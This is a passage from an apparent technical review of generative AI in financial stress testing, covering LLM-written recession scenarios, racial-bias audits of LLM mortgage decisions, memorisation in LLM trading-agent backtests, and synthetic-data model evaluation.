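The choice has direct costs for a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and collects a deposit, called initial margin, to cover losses if a member defaults. *Hypothetical Market Data Scenario Generation Using Generative AI* (Shah, Viklund and Aoki, 2025), a study for the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation, used futures on a Japanese interest rate to compare a neural generator with principal component analysis, an older method that recombines the main patterns in past data. The neural generator's scenarios were more diverse and changed expected shortfall more. The comparison does not show which expected shortfall was more accurate. This matters because too little margin leaves the clearing house exposed, while too much ties up its members' money. The paper states that the clearing house does not intend to use generative AI to create scenarios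 for initial margin.

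## Experiments with economic scenarios written by language models

Users of generators fitted to market data must still choose which economic environment to simulate. A language model can write a description of one on request. The fullest test of this approach is the revised version of Soleimani's study, which uses runs from August 2026. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, each wrote recession scenarios for the G7 economies in late 2027.

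Soleimani wrote 30 prompts by hand, each with its own story, such as a cyberattack or a crash in commodity prices. Each prompt was used for all seven countries in four versions: with forecasts for similar economies that software retrieved, with recent news headlines, with both, and with neither. Each run was therefore intended to produce 7 × 30 × 4 = 840 scenarios.

### From a Canadian forecast to a portfolio loss

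In one example, the prompt asked GPT for a Canadian scenario with a financial contagion and suggested a range for how far growth should fall below the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 forecast for 2027. That forecast had growth of 1.9% and inflation of 2.1%, and the Bank of Canada's policy rate was 2.25%.

GPT returned a record in JSON, a text format that software can read. In the scenario, falling prices for US corporate debt and technology shares cause losses at banks and funds, and Canada's housing market and commodity exports suffer. Growth drops to −3.8%, inflation to 1.4% and the policy rate to 1.25%. The record also lists exposed sectors and labels the scenario "systemic", the most severe of three tiers.

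Software subtracted the forecast, which gave a growth shortfall of 5.7 percentage points. It then applied a plausibility gate, which rejects growth above 10% or below −10%, inflation above 20%, and a policy rate outside −1% to 15%. The gate also rejects a deep recession in which inflation falls while the central bank raises rates for no credible reason. Each scenario must also score at least 2.5 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 5, and the Canadian scenario scored 5.

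The next step decides how turbulent markets should be. A text classifier read only the story and gave it a 58% probability of describing stress, 39% of describing a crisis and 3% of describing normal conditions. Counting stress as a half and crisis as one produces a narrative score *ρ* of 0.68. The severity index is

*λ = ½(0.5g + 0.3π + 0.2r)^1.3 + ½ρ*

where *g*, *π* and *r* are scores from 0 to 1 for the growth shortfall and for rises in inflation and the policy rate. The growth score reaches its maximum at a shortfall of five points, so *g* is 1 here. Inflation and the policy rate fell, so the other two scores are 0, and *λ* is about 0.54. The simulation therefore combined 54% of the variances and correlations from past crises with 46% of those from the calm years 2012 to 2019.

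The economic changes also shift average returns, through three statistical factors that mainly track US shares, gold and Treasury bonds. Soleimani assumed that shares fall 3.5% for each point of lost growth, so the Canadian scenario lowers them by about 20% over the quarter. The program simulated 20,000 quarters for a portfolio of 60% US shares, 30% Treasuries and 10% gold, then divided the resulting 95% value at risk (VaR) by the portfolio's ordinary VaR of 4.9%. This multiple averaged 3.94 over the 838 GPT scenarios that passed the gate, equivalent to a quarterly loss of about 19%. It falls to 2.43 when the ordinary VaR comes from a standard volatility model (GARCH), which gives a higher figure.

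The calculation takes no account of which country is in recession, so a given fall in growth hurts US shares equally whether it happens in Italy or the United States. In the same calculation, a rate cut by the Bank of Canada raises the price of US Treasuries as much as a cut by the Federal Reserve.

### Prompts set the severity

Each prompt belonged to one of three severity tiers and gave an approximate range for the growth shortfall. The table shows the average shortfall in percentage points for each tier the model declared, with the standard deviation in brackets.

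| Declared tier | GPT-5.6-luna | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | 1.98 (0.25) | 2.84 (1.76) |
| Severe | 3.99 (0.49) | 3.96 (1.99) |
| Systemic | 6.32 (0.58) | 5.43 (2.91) |

GPT's averages were within 0.2 points of the middle of each band, although the bands were two to five points wide and the prompts included an instruction not to default to the middle. In an analysis of variance, the choice of prompt accounted for 87% of the variation in GPT's VaR multiples after allowing for country, retrieval and news. Soleimani points out that much of this result is built into the design through the use of bands.

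Another run removed the bands. GPT's recessions were milder without them, with the average shortfall falling from 3.85 to 2.20 points. The standard deviation fell from 1.48 to 0.63, and the average VaR multiple across two test portfolios fell from 4.06 to 3.36. GPT still labelled 95% of these scenarios "severe", although their average shortfall was close to that of the "contained" scenarios in the main run. A risk committee that asks for a severe recession without giving a number may therefore get a fairly mild one.

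The scenarios also reflected less knowledge of individual countries than the differences in average shortfall suggest. GPT gave every country a recession of roughly similar depth, from −2.0% in the United States to −3.0% in Italy. The shortfall is the growth forecast minus the growth in the scenario, so for recessions of similar depth, a higher forecast produces a larger shortfall. The United States had the largest average shortfall and Italy the smallest, and differences in the forecasts explain 84% of the variation between countries.

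The ten scenarios with the highest expected shortfall all came from one prompt, about contagion from emerging markets, so leaving out that prompt would remove the most extreme losses from the results. Scenarios from the same prompt are also so alike that passing all 838 would provide little more evidence than 30 independent passes. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 10%, rather than the 0.4% that 838 independent passes would give. Even 10% is too low, because the 30 prompts are not a random sample of possible recessions.

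### Errors that pass the gate

The gate rejected 0.2% of GPT's scenarios in the main run and 11.4% of Llama's. It rejected none of GPT's scenarios without bands, so it did not affect how mild they were. Soleimani calls it a guardrail and says that passing it does not show that a macroeconomist would find a scenario realistic.

A simple arithmetic check found far more errors. Each record contained the new level of each variable and the model's figure for how much it had changed. In 90% of Llama's accepted scenarios, at least one stated change was off by more than half a percentage point. For example, a fall in growth from 1.9% to −2% might be described as a drop of two points instead of 3.9. GPT's figures agreed in every scenario.

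These errors affected the comparison between the models. Llama's average VaR multiple was 4.28, against 4.06 for GPT, which suggests that Llama generated more severe crises. When Soleimani used Llama's stated changes instead of its levels, the multiple fell to 3.99 and the differences between countries nearly disappeared.

The scenarios' stories were also only loosely connected to their numbers. Among GPT's severe and systemic scenarios, which made up nearly three-quarters of the total, the classifier's narrative score had no reliable relationship with the growth shortfall. Llama's scenarios showed no reliable relationship in any tier. The classifier is a weak measure of severity because nobody has checked its scores against experts' judgements of economic severity. Still, a committee that approves a frightening story should not assume its numbers are equally severe.

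Repeating the GPT run with identical settings reproduced only 54% of the growth figures and 57% of the titles, but the average VaR multiple was 4.06 both times. A bank can therefore expect stable averages from this method, but it would need to save any scenario it wants to reuse.

### The constant behind the loss multiples

The assumption that shares fall 3.5% for each point of lost growth has a large effect on the results. With a fall of 2%, GPT's average VaR multiple is 3.48, and with 5% it is 4.61. Soleimani tried to replace the assumption with an estimate from 43 quarters of US data, but found that weaker growth went with higher share returns, the opposite of what the study assumes. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in shares per point of lost growth ran from −0.24% to 0.12%, far below every value used in the study.

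Recessions may still hurt shares. Share prices often fall before output does, so comparing the two within the same quarter can miss the connection. The sample also includes the second quarter of 2020, when US output collapsed while shares recovered from their March low, and one such quarter can dominate a sample of 43. But because the estimate failed, the study has no evidence for the size of its losses. The multiple of four depends on the assumed link being right, so a bank could not use it to decide how much capital to hold.

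The multiples also depend on other choices made by hand. They rise almost linearly with the assumed share response, and extending the line to a response of zero gives a multiple of about 2.7. Two-thirds of the headline figure would therefore remain even if a recession had no effect on average returns. Much of this remainder comes from the crisis-period variances and correlations, whose weight depends on *λ*. The classifier never labelled a story "normal", so *λ* never fell below 0.29 in the main run, and even the mildest scenario gave substantial weight to crisis conditions.

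The simulated losses also have thinner tails than real ones. Expected shortfall was 1.86 times value at risk in the historical data, but only about 1.15 times in the scenarios. The program draws Gaussian returns around a lower average, so it makes a typical quarter much worse without making the worst quarters exceptionally bad.

Retrieval and news had no detectable effect on GPT's results in the main run, but the experiment was very unlikely to detect one. The added text could affect losses only by changing the three economic figures or through a term that contributed less than 0.6% of the total. When Soleimani removed the severity bands, giving GPT more freedom over the numbers, news had a small but statistically significant effect.

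These results all come from two portfolios of exchange-traded funds, the mixed one and another with equal amounts in ten US industry sectors. Soleimani did not test a deployed machine-learning model, such as a lender's default model. Testing one would require more than the three variables in these scenarios. A mortgage model may need unemployment and house prices, and a tester would have to work out how a fall in growth changes individual borrowers' incomes and debts, with evidence for each step.

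### Links learned from data

An older approach learns the connections between variables from data. Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti (2017), in *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing*, built a network in which each variable is either up or down and arrows represent possible causes. An arrow from *u* to *v* is allowed only if *u* comes before *v* and makes it more likely:

*P(v | u) > P(v | not u)*

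For example, if a bank's shares fall on 70% of days that follow a market fall and on 40% of other days, a market fall counts as a possible cause. The philosopher Patrick Suppes called this a *prima facie* ("at first sight") cause, because something else may explain both events. The algorithm then searches for the set of permitted arrows that best fits the data, with a penalty for each arrow.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated returns for ten stock portfolios that depended on five market factors, so they knew which arrows were correct. They also repeated the search on resampled data and kept only the arrows that appeared at least half the time. With 5,000 observations, the method missed 33% of the true arrows, and 48% of the arrows it found, which a risk manager would read as causes, were false. An ordinary Bayesian network, which does not impose Suppes's conditions, missed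 86%, and 66% of its arrows were false. Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra information that factors come before stocks, which the researchers gave their algorithm.

To find stressed states, the researchers drew 1,000 scenarios from the network and labelled as risky the 100 in which the fewest stocks rose. A decision tree then identified the combinations of factors that led to those scenarios. When the researchers fixed all five factors at "down" and drew 100 new scenarios, at most one of the ten stocks rose in 84 of them. This method produces bad outcomes efficiently, but the result is hardly surprising because the simulated stocks generally rose and fell with the factors.

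The method used by Gao and colleagues shows which combinations are dangerous for a portfolio, and Soleimani's pipeline has no comparable step. But their method gives even less control over severity than the pipeline does, since "down" covers both a 1% fall and a 40% fall. They acknowledge that sampling only the risky branches also gives no estimate of how likely those branches are. They expected experts to discard implausible scenarios, and they left tests on real data for later.

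Other generators estimate numerical relationships. *MuSE*, a European Central Bank working paper by Brautigam, Figueres and colleagues, draws financial shocks from a model of how daily indicators move together and uses them to simulate many adverse scenarios. *A Three-Factor Hull-White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (2026) similarly estimates the link between the economy and financial markets, and its rules for interest rates of different maturities prevent riskless profits. It was written partly because randomly drawn paths can combine sharp rate rises with implausible inflation. Such models base the severity of their scenarios on data, so they depend on the historical record, as data-based models usually do.

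### Comparisons with economists and supervisors

No published study appears to have asked economists to rate stress scenarios from language models, or to have compared such scenarios systematically with a supervisor's. Soleimani did neither. A rough calculation suggests the language models' scenarios would differ from a supervisor's. The largest growth shortfall in the main GPT run was 7.5 points, which implies a 26% fall in US shares at the assumed rate. That is less than half the fall in the Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenario, though the two scenarios cover different periods.

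The closest experiments are studies of language models' economic forecasts. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared GPT-4o's forecasts with those of the European Central Bank's panel of professional forecasters. Such comparisons can overstate a language model's accuracy, because its training data may include the outcomes. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them "largely inaccurate and stale". When prompts asked for forecasts as if from an earlier date, the results were comparable to those of standard methods. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) changed the date in the prompt to test whether forecasts relied on outcomes in the training data.

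The same problem affects Soleimani's proposal to generate scenarios for a period that has already passed and score them against what happened. Saving scenarios now and scoring them later would be safer. Even then, a severe scenario is not wrong just because no recession occurs. It would be fairer to check, after a downturn, whether inflation and interest rates responded as they did in the scenarios.

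Another language model is a poor substitute for experts in judging scenarios. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of risks from AI in the workplace, 45 workers rated the plausibility of scenarios generated for their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5. A language model rated a larger set at 4.81 for plausibility but gave lower ratings than the workers did for usefulness, so subtracting a fixed amount from its scores would not correct the difference.

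Severity is easier to check because economists can estimate how likely a recession of a given depth is. Dallari and Gattini (2026) did this for the European Banking Authority's adverse scenarios using growth-at-risk, a method that estimates the probability of different growth rates under current conditions. Except in 2021 and 2023, growth in the scenarios was below the 10th percentile, so growth that weak had less than a one-in-ten chance under the model. Applying the method to GPT's scenarios would show whether the recessions with bands or those without were closer to a supervisor's standard.

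### Variety of stories and control of severity

Banks have a direct interest in how supervisors choose severity because the stress test results partly determine large banks' capital requirements, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 final supervisory stress test scenarios* (2026). Six trade associations objected to the proposed scenarios for that reason, according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. For 2026, the Federal Reserve relied more on a published economic model to keep growth, unemployment and inflation consistent, as Heer notes in *Bridging the gap*. A bank that used a language model would also have to justify the severity it chose, so it is useful that GPT tends to return roughly the number it was given.

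However, GPT's scenarios were less varied. Llama's growth shortfalls varied four to seven times as much within a tier, but some of that variation may reflect Llama's failure to keep track of the forecast. Asking many simulated people may not add enough variety. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, gave thousands of language-model agents different backgrounds and beliefs, but the agents' expectations about inflation and unemployment were still more alike than those of human participants.

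Rules can produce variety more systematically. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) specified which events can follow others, and their program lists every distinct outcome reachable within a fixed number of events. Starting from relations between six countries in January 2021 and allowing five events, it produced eight scenarios with wars between five of the 15 pairs of countries. Three of those wars had broken out by January 2026. A similar exercise on shipping included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The researchers wrote the rules after these events, so hindsight may have helped. The program cannot produce events missing from its rules.

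A bank could combine these methods by choosing the growth shortfall from a probability scale, using rules to list different causes, and asking a language model to describe how each cause would spread through the economy. The same shortfall can then test different weaknesses. A recession with falling interest rates reduces payments on variable-rate loans, while one with rising rates increases them just as borrowers lose income. The prompts set no range for the policy rate or inflation. GPT produced both kinds of recession, with policy rate changes from −2.75 to +3.5 points. The choice of prompt still explained 92% of the variation in inflation, so a new kind of story is likely to add more variety than rerunning the same 30 prompts.

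## Audit experiments on language models that lend or trade

A language model can also be the model under test. Some language models recommend whether to approve a loan, and others choose trades for investors based on prices and news. In an audit experiment, researchers change one element of the input, keep everything else the same and compare the two outputs. They choose the change in advance instead of searching for the smallest one that alters a credit decision, so they can measure how often that change affects the output.

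A model fails a test if its output changes when it should stay the same, or if it doesn't move in the expected direction. A mortgage decision should not depend on race, but a trading agent (a program that asks a language model what to buy and sell) should normally be less inclined to buy a company that reports worse sales. If a model repeats 95% of its decisions after the change, the result is therefore mostly reassuring when the applicant's race was changed, but worrying when the company's sales were. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends specifying before the comparison which decisions should stay the same and which may change.

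Testers also need to distinguish the number of changed decisions from the gap in rejection rates between groups. Suppose a model judges 100 applications, each in a Black and a white version, and rejects only the Black version of 15 and only the white version of five. The decision differs for 20 applications, but the gap in rejection rates is ten percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired decisions, divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. Here the result is (15 − 5)²/20 = 5, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If both counts were ten, the gap and the statistic would be zero, although 20 decisions would still differ. Submitting identical applications twice would show how many of those differences come from random variation in the model's answers.

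### Mortgage applications with the race changed

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, started from 1,000 real US mortgage applications made in 2022. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers gave each application a score of 640, 715 or 790 and labelled the applicant Black or white. That made six versions of each application, or 6,000 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Each prompt also gave the applicant's income, debts, loan amount, property value and state, and asked for a decision and an interest rate. The basic analysis estimates

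*y = β₁ × credit score + β₂ × Black + loan effect + error*

where *y* is the decision or the rate, and *Black* is 1 or 0. The loan effect absorbs everything that the six versions have in common. Since every loan appears with both labels at every score, *β₂* is simply the average difference between the paired answers.

GPT-4 Turbo approved applications labeled as from Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often and set their interest rates 0.35 points higher. A credit score 61 points higher raised approvals by 4.3 points, so the label lowered approvals about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score. The gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 points in approvals and 0.47 points in interest rates. On a $334,000 loan, the higher rate would cost about $99 more a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

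All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, set higher rates for Black applicants. Approval decisions were a less reliable sign of racial disparity. The smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone, so its approvals showed no gap even though it charged Black applicants more. Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers to nearly all prompts about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants. An audit that dropped prompts without usable answers would miss this difference.

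Bowen and colleagues also compared the models' answers with some real outcomes by matching 1,000 approved loans to records of credit scores and later payments. They found no significant difference in delinquency between Black and white borrowers. But when the prompt included the borrower's actual race, the model set higher rates for Black borrowers, even after adjustment for credit quality. The gap therefore looks like a pricing error as well as unequal treatment, although the data cover only approved borrowers.

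### Names instead of labels

A lender is unlikely to put an applicant's race in a prompt, but names and addresses can suggest it. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. With cities instead of names, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant.

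Newer audits that rely on names have found less. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the name. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), and the choice between rating and ranking had effects comparable to those of demographics. A lender should therefore run its audit in the answer format it will use in practice.

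*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) likewise found no significant gap in the mortgage decisions of Google's Gemma-3-12B between applicants with typically Black names and those with typically white names, though it reports bias in the model's internal workings. These results are encouraging, but a name is a weak signal of race, and detecting an effect as small as the 1.3 points in the 2024 experiment takes a large sample.

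### Neighbourhoods and the reasons for a denial

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each, changing the neighbourhood to a mostly white area with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. The prompts gave the area's minority share and relative income but not the applicant's race.

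Three of the four small open models denied the minority-area version of an application significantly more often than the white-area version. The gap was largest for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% when the same applications were moved to white areas.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions. US model risk guidance excludes generative AI, but Regulation B, a fair-lending rule, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, and an applicant can't learn what to correct from "Other". Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for minority areas in seven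 of 15 combinations of state and group, although the prompts contained no credit history.

The size of these gaps may not carry over to a working system. The models had little financial information, with no credit scores or savings, so they may have given the neighbourhood more weight. The two versions could also differ in relative area income by up to 10%, so some of the gap may come from income. Changing only the minority share would show whether it does. Agarwal and colleagues did not test larger or proprietary models, which they think lenders are more likely to use.

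### Instructions to be fair

When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in the 2024 experiment, the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by about 30%.

Instructions were much less reliable in the neighbourhood audit by Agarwal and colleagues. The table shows the average gap in denial rates between minority and white areas, in percentage points.

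| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. With that instruction, minority-area applications received "Other" as the reason significantly more often in 35 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20.

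The experiments vary in too many ways to show why their results differ. One used a large commercial model and an explicit race label, while the other used small models and a neighbourhood instead of a race label. Agarwal and colleagues also used a chat format that most of their models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. A lender that relies on a fairness instruction needs to test it with its own model and prompt.

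### The proxy objection

The most serious objection to changing a race label is that everything correlated with race stays the same. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants are equally likely to repay, but 600 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white applicants live in a district where the model wrongly rejects a fifth of applicants. It therefore wrongly rejects 120 Black applicants and 20 white ones from that district. Changing the race label on any application would leave the decision the same, so the audit would find no failures. The district acts as a proxy, a feature that carries information about race.

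A model that never receives the applicant's race passes this kind of test automatically. Bowen and colleagues state that their main estimate covers only the direct effect of the race label and excludes any effect through income, debt or loan size.

Unequal approval rates do not prove discrimination. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that race-blind government underwriting systems approve minority applicants less often. Those applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage, and observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. A fully causal test would change an applicant's race and let income, wealth and neighbourhood change with it. The test would need equations for how race affects each of them, and a judgement about which of them a lender may use.

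Changing a proxy directly is easier, but makes it less clear whether a changed decision is a failure. Race should never affect the decision, but a city might have a legitimate connection with risk, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. Repayment records can help to show whether the model's use of location is justified. If the model in the example rejects people because it overestimates risk in the district, approved borrowers from there should default less often than it predicted.

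### Trading agents before and after the knowledge cutoff

The main worry in trading is that a language model has already read about the market history used to test it. A backtest on dates before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end, may measure recall instead of skill.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents), all using OpenAI's GPT-4o with a knowledge cutoff in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in each period, but every agent did worse in the later one. Total returns fell by 50% (TradingAgents) to 72% (FinMem), and Sharpe ratios by 51% (QuantAgent) to 62% (FinCon).

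This is what memorisation would produce, but two half-years are little evidence. A Sharpe ratio estimated over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five results are not independent because the agents shared a language model and a market. The paper also says that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" after the cutoff, but in its own results for July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents beat buying and holding on all six assets tested, returning 59% against 28% on NVIDIA shares.

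Two further experiments give better evidence that memorization is a problem. GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023, such as NVIDIA's closing price on a given day, and scored 85% to 93% on average depending on the type of question. Li and colleagues then trained two small models on Dow Jones shares from 2020 to 2022 and backtested them on the first half of 2022, a period included in the training data. Accuracy in the backtest rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

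### An altered NVIDIA earnings report

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents relied on such memories by altering market data from before the cutoff, at 30 dates for each of ten American stocks. They changed or removed news, replaced prices with historical averages or random paths, and altered technical indicators and factors such as the price-earnings ratio. An agent that recalls what the stock did next, rather than reasoning from its input, should repeat its decision despite these changes.

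One case concerns NVIDIA's earnings report of 25 May 2022. The researchers changed the news but left the share prices and technical indicators alone.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $8.29 billion | $7.64 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $3.75 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Gaming revenue | $3.62 billion | $2.95 billion |
| Forecast for the next quarter | $8.10 billion | $7.50 billion |

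The altered news also described the results as below expectations. Suppose an agent gives buying, holding and selling probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% after the original report, and 60%, 25% and 15% after the altered one. Three measures summarise its response:

- Prediction consistency is the share of decisions that stay the same. The agent buys both times, so this case counts as unchanged.
- Confidence invariance is one minus the average change in confidence among unchanged decisions, here 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.
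- The input dependency score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, here 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15), or about 0.02.

Li and colleagues treat high values of the first two measures and a low value of the third as signs of memorisation. By that standard, this agent appears to have memorised, although it responded in the right direction and only stayed on the same side of its threshold for buying. In the actual experiment, prediction consistency ranged from 69% for TradingAgents to 82% for FinMem.

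The altered report also breaks a plausibility constraint. It lowers data-centre and gaming revenue by a combined $1.37 billion but total revenue by only $0.65 billion. This implies that NVIDIA's other businesses brought in $1.64 billion instead of $0.92 billion.

In another case, from October 2022, it is unclear even whether the changes should make a trader more or less willing to buy. Over the five days of real prices, Tesla shares dropped by about 7.5%, then recovered to near their starting price. The researchers replaced these prices with a fall of about 5%, but the accompanying indicators became less negative. One of them, the relative strength index, moved from "oversold" to "neutral".

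### When repeating a decision is correct

An unchanged decision does not always show memorisation. The altered fact may be irrelevant or too weak to outweigh the rest. The decision may also rest on facts that were not altered. In one scenario, the technology sector fell instead of rising but Apple's own prices stayed the same, so an agent that wanted Apple shares for reasons specific to the company could sensibly still buy them.

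An agent can also be highly consistent because it favors one action. If it ignores its input and buys 80% of the time, holds 10% and sells 10%, two independent decisions will match 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). This requires no memory and is close to TradingAgents' 69%.

The results for the five agents do not fit the memory explanation either. QuantAgent repeated more decisions than FinCon, 78% against 71%, but its Sharpe ratio fell less after the cutoff. A better test would also make the same changes on dates after the cutoff. If agents ignored the changes only on the earlier dates, memory would be the likely reason.

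The problem also affects FactFin, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. In FactFin, the language model writes trading rules as computer code instead of making each decision itself. A search program tries variations of the code, and a simulator runs them on altered data. FactFin then selects the strategy *C* that minimises

*α × PC(C) + β × CI(C) − γ × IDS(C)*

where *PC*, *CI* and *IDS* are the three measures above and the Greek letters are weights. It is no surprise that FactFin scored best on measures that it had used for selection. It repeated only 24% to 34% of its decisions after the data changed. A program that chose at random between buying, holding and selling would repeat about a third, so such low scores could come from instability as easily as from good reasoning.

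FactFin's returns after the cutoff are more persuasive. From July 2024 to June 2025, it had the highest return on all six assets, including 37% on Apple, where the best rival made 28% and buying and holding lost 3%. Adding the simulator raised the return from 28% to 37% on Apple and from 131% to 165% on Tesla. But a Sharpe ratio from one year has a standard error of about 1, and FactFin's Sharpe ratio was only 0.12 to 0.60 higher than its best rival's. Comparing strategies on the same asset removes some of that uncertainty, but more years of returns are needed to show that the method works.

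### Tests on 2026 models

Newer studies repeat parts of this work with better controls. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly US economic data with the date shown, hidden or falsified. For each version, Jia measured how much more often a model made bearish predictions in crisis months than in calm ones. Adding the date alone significantly widened that gap in all six models from 2026 and four of five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models where the effect was measurable. The 2026 models also made more pessimistic predictions when data from another period carried a false crisis date. Jia notes that this shows knowledge of the period, but not necessarily recall of what the market did next.

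A model can also remember how stocks moved without that memory affecting its decisions. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, and its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their actual moves. But its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' names. Wang also ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash as trading agents with names and dates hidden. When a stock they held had a bad headline, they sold it 31.4% of the time, compared with 31.2% when they could not see the headlines. Wang attributes these sales to what the prices already showed. The stocks then beat an S&P 500 fund by about 1.1% over the next 20 trading days, so ignoring the headlines was not a mistake.

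These agents would score high on prediction consistency if a tester removed the bad news, even though they had no names or dates to prompt their memory. A model might still recognise a famous crash from prices alone, but a more natural explanation is that prices already reflected the news.

The best evidence of memory affecting trades comes from comparing results with company names shown and hidden, before and after a model's training cutoff. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) made this comparison for 598 earnings announcements. Before its cutoff, a multi-step agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 0.33% per announcement with names and 0.01% without them. After the cutoff, it lost 0.26% per announcement with names, and names no longer gave it an advantage. For the other three models tested on all the announcements, hiding the names made little difference in either period.

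In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna received only the stock's ticker symbol and the dates, and correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. The first figure is clearly better than chance. The drop is less certain, because the later period had only 137 announcements and the difference has a standard error of nearly five points.

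The comparison across the cutoff is necessary because a model can use a company's name to recall general knowledge about the company as well as the outcome, and that knowledge can help or mislead it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes research in which general knowledge of a company distracted a model more than hindsight helped it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) concludes that memorisation depends on the input, target, model and prompt, so a firm cannot assume that a result for one agent applies to another.

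The cutoff date also needs checking. In Jia's tests, models' usable knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the date their developers gave. If a tester splits the data at the official date, the later period will still be free of memorised data, but the earlier one will include months outside the model's usable knowledge, which makes memorisation look weaker than it is.

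## Studies that compare synthetic tests with real performance

To learn whether a test on generated data predicts real performance, researchers need both results for the same model. A test can misestimate error rates and still rank models well. For example, it might put one model's error rate at 25% when it is really 21%, yet rank eight candidate models in nearly the right order. A validator could use that test to choose a model, but not to state the chosen model's error rate.

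### How 3S Testing works

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, proposed 3S Testing (synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing) for cases where the real test set has too few people of some kind. It has four steps:

1. **Fit a conditional generator** to the real test set, including the outcomes. Such a generator can produce records with a chosen characteristic, such as borrowers over 75. The study used CTGAN, a GAN adapted to tables.
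2. **Create the test set.** For a small group, the generator produces extra members. For a shifted population, the tester draws the changed variable from its new distribution, and the generator fills in the other variables.
3. **Run the model** and compare its predictions with the generated outcomes.
4. **Repeat with several generators,** each trained from a different random start. The estimate is their average, plus or minus two standard deviations.

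Suppose a lender's test set has only 20 borrowers over 75, and the model correctly classifies 80% of borrowers that age. Accuracy measured on those 20 has a standard error of nine percentage points. With 2,000 generated borrowers, the sampling error falls below one point, but the error from differences between generated and real borrowers remains. Generating more borrowers adds no information about people over 75, but the generator can apply what it learned from younger borrowers, which helps if default depends on income and debt in much the same way at all ages.

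If five generators give accuracies of 78%, 78%, 80%, 81% and 83%, the average is 80% and the interval runs from about 76% to 84%. The interval reflects only how much the accuracies vary between generators. All five generators were trained on the same records, so they can share an error that the interval does not cover.

### Small groups and shifted populations

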